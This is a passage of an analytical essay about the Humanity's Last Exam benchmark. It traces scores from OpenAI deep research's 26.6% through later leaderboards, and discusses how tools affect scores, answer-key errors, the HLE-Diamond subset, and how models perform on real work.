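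Few people used the 26.6% score to make a dated forecast. The clearest example is Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest. In a note of 10 February 2025, quoted by McKenna, he wrote that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months" if new models mastered it about as fast as weaker models had mastered earlier exams. His argument was much the same as that of the exam's makers, but with a higher target and a slightly later deadline.

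Others cited the score as a sign of rapid progress but made no predictions. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who had covered the exam's release, noted that the best score was 8.3% when he wrote his article. Ten days later it was 26.6%, and five models had passed the old record. Only five entries in OpenAI's launch table are above 8.3%, and two of them, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were already in the exam's first published results.

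Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Roose in *We're in Deep Research*, found the jump "quite big" even though deep research had tools and a stronger model. He thought it confirmed a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a new exam would soon be necessary. He and Miles Brundage cited the score when they criticized the lack of a system card. Brundage spoke of a "doubling", so he was evidently comparing deep research with o3-mini rather than o1.

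Dan Hendrycks said the model did very well across many topics. According to McKenna, he considered it safe to say that humans had met their match on such questions once models scored above 50%. He gave no date for when models would reach that score.

McKenna's article opens by suggesting that AI may be more than a quarter of the way past the boundaries of human knowledge. This assumes that every point on the exam is equally hard to gain and that 100% marks the limit of what people know. But the exam's makers chose the questions because a particular generation of models got them wrong, and some answers in the key are incorrect.

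Two major reference works were little help in judging the result. The first *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out on 29 January 2025, four days before the launch. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* listed the exam among the harder benchmarks researchers had developed because models had saturated the popular ones.

During launch week, Altman estimated that deep research could do "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks", a claim that did not depend on the exam. Mowshowitz agreed that it could probably do 1%, but thought the same of older models with a little extra software around them. Most respondents to a poll he cited put the figure between 0.1% and 1%.

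### Was the jump evidence of fast progress?

Deep research doubled the best earlier score, and later tests of o3 suggest that most of its lead over o1 came from a better model. Perplexity came close within two weeks, reporting 21.1% for its own research agent on 14 February, so the result did not depend on something only OpenAI could do.

The jump from o1's score to deep research's is a poor basis for extrapolation, because a rate of progress needs at least two comparable measurements and the test conditions changed between them. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, about two months before deep research. If we ignore the change in conditions and assume another 17.5 points every two months, models should have reached 50% before the end of April 2025. Models using tools didn't reach 50% on the full exam until December.

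The exam's low starting scores are another reason for caution. o1 and its contemporaries had only narrowly failed some of the questions that passed the filter, and a slightly better model can answer those. Scores should therefore rise quickly at first and then more slowly.

Later scores do not fit that pattern well. The best score with tools rose by about 3.4 points a month from February to July 2025, by 1.1 points a month from July to mid-December, and by 3.8 points a month, the fastest of the three rates, from then until April 2026.

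### The best scores after February 2025

These figures come from Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects developers' self-reported scores, including Zoom's own. The scores without tools come from separate tests. The table gives each score in percent under the month of the system's release, except for two of the scores without tools. These are the score for o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, two days before deep research, and the August 2025 figure, which is the top score on a leaderboard at that time.

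| Month | Best score with tools, all questions | High score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research, 26.6 | o3-mini (high), 13.0, text-only |
| April 2025 | – | o3, 20.3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy, 44.4 | – |
| August 2025 | – | top of Scale Labs' leaderboard, 25.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4, text-only |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0; Zoom Federated AI, 53.0 | – |
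| February 2026 | Poetiq Meta-System, 55.0 | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 58.7 | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 64.7 | – |

Models without tools took at least six months to match deep research's 26.6%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses the standard prompt and grading of Phan and colleagues, the top score on 7 August 2025 was 25.3%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Anyone who took 26.6% as the level models could already reach from memory and reasoning alone would have overestimated them.

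If scores with tools count, the forecast of a score above 50% by the end of 2025 came true two days before the deadline, when Zoom's agent scored 53.0% on 29 December. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached exactly 50.0% on 11 December, which was not enough to exceed 50%. The margin of error on 2,500 questions is about 2 points, so Zoom's score was clearly above 50%.

Counting only the text questions, the forecast came true five months early, in July, when xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy. The same system fell short on the full exam, with 44.4%. If both figures come from one run, it answered about 1,094 of the 2,158 text questions correctly but only about 16 of the 342 questions with images. Excluding the image questions had hardly mattered for o1.

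The exam's makers tested models without tools, and under that condition the forecast was too optimistic. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the text-only questions, the highest of the 2025 models tested. The tests used the exam's standard prompt and averaged five attempts at each question.

Downing's forecast failed even counting scores achieved with tools. On 10 February 2026, exactly a year after his note, the company Poetiq published the best score to date, 55.0%. That was far below the scores of 90% or more that had saturated MMLU.

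When Zoom AI last updated the list, on 23 July 2026, deep research ranked 38th of 39 entries on the full exam, ahead of only Perplexity's agent, which came out the same month as deep research. Much smaller models had also passed it on the text-only questions, including MiroThinker, an open model with 30 billion parameters that scored 33.4% in November 2025. Zoom also marks entries whose developers mention some filtering against leaked answers. Deep research and Grok 4 Heavy are unmarked, which may only mean that their developers did not describe any filtering.

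### Tools came to matter more

Tools raised o3's score by 4.6 points. Comparing Zoom's list with the tests by Zhai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much tools raised later models' scores.

| Model | With tools (%) | Without tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | 40.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 45.5 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.2 | 30.0 | 13 |
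| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.8 | 24.9 | 16 |

The two columns come from different testers, who may have let the models reason for different lengths of time. Except for o3's, the scores without tools cover only the text questions, and so does DeepSeek's score with tools. Since models usually do better on the text questions than on the whole exam, the differences for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models are, if anything, too small.

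Most of these models gained two or three times as much from tools as o3 had. By then, developers had spent a year training models to search and run code, which probably explains part of the increase. More material about the exam had also accumulated online, and not every developer filtered it out. Either way, the finding that most of deep research's gain came from the model rather than the tools does not apply to the 2026 scores.

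### Wrong answers in the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 30% of the answers were likely wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report errors. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so a 30% error rate in those subjects would by itself make about 5% of the exam's answers wrong.

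The screening helps explain how so many errors got in. If the answer submitted with a question was wrong, a model that solved the question correctly was marked as failing it, and the question passed the screening. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models fail 15% of the 950 sound ones. About 142 sound questions pass, along with practically all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 26%. The overall pass rate in this example is 19%, close to the real one of about 13,000 in 70,000 attempts. Human reviewers then had a few minutes per question to catch the errors.

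Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 641 questions passed unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose or combined them. The experts revised 1,170 questions and could not settle whether the other 689 were correct.

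These numbers make the exam look worse than it is, because many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect grading. Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer in 624 cases, a quarter of the exam.

One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes the next words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the proposals would be accepted if both were the same model. According to the answer key, the rate was slightly below 1 because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In theory it is exactly 1, because acceptance depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which are equal here, so a model that reasoned correctly got no credit.

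The seven tested models scored about 8 to 12 points higher with the corrected questions and answers. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. So even on the corrected exam, the best model released in 2025 scored slightly under 50% without tools.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. GPT-5.2 reportedly answered 52% of the repaired text questions correctly, but only about 40% of those left alone. The repairs may have made some questions easier by adding missing information. The experts had also seen the models' answers, which could have drawn them towards answers that models tend to give. But the gap could also exist without inflated scores, because the questions left alone include the unsettled ones, many of which may still have wrong answers.

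The effect on deep research's score can be estimated with a simple formula. Let *w* be the share of the key that is wrong, and assume that a model never gets credit on those questions. Then

measured score = (1 − *w*) × share of questions the model truly gets right

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model would score only 90%, and deep research's measured 26.6% corresponds to a true score of 29.6% (26.6 / 0.9). The same correction raises o1's score from 9.1% to 10.1%. The gap between the two grows from 17.5 to 19.4 points, but deep research's score is still 2.9 times as high as o1's.

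However, models did get some credit on faulty questions. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested matched the original answer key on 8% to 20% of them. If a quarter of the questions were faulty and deep research matched the key on a tenth of those, it answered about 32% of the sound questions correctly. This estimate is rough because deep research's score comes from the first release of the exam, before the makers removed the errors that outsiders had reported.

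Errors in the answer key could also explain why the top score stopped rising after April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, scored 64.5%, about the same as Mythos Preview two months earlier. If a fifth or a quarter of the key's answers were wrong, those models would already be getting most of the remaining questions right.

### HLE-Diamond

On 22 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions from the exam. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, describes the subset on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The company gives models one attempt at each question and no tools, and it now lists the original exam among its "legacy" tests.

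| Model | Developer | Accuracy on HLE-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 80.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 72.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 71.3 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 44.9 |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 43.7 |

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on these scores is about 3 points. Fable's lead is therefore real, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are effectively tied.

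Deep research's 26.6% and later scores on HLE-Diamond come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that accuracy has tripled. Deep research answered 3,000 questions, including faulty and easily searched ones that the makers later removed. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, with a different mix of subjects and skills. Choosing sounder questions also raises scores without any improvement in the models, because models lose fewer points to errors in the answer key. A fair comparison would need a score for deep research on the same 1,000 questions.

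### Forecasts and real work in late 2026

Forecasts of other measures mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas on this exam Downing expected too much and the makers' forecast held only with tools. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Professional-level forecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

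Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly, probably in part because some of its answers are faulty, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI as a whole has advanced.

High scores do not guarantee good work, either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and designing three working electronic devices. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. It published the results on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

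Epoch graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 also leads on HLE-Diamond, though by only 8 points, while the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

The models did best at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. An exam that supplies the question and asks for one short answer reveals little of these weaknesses.
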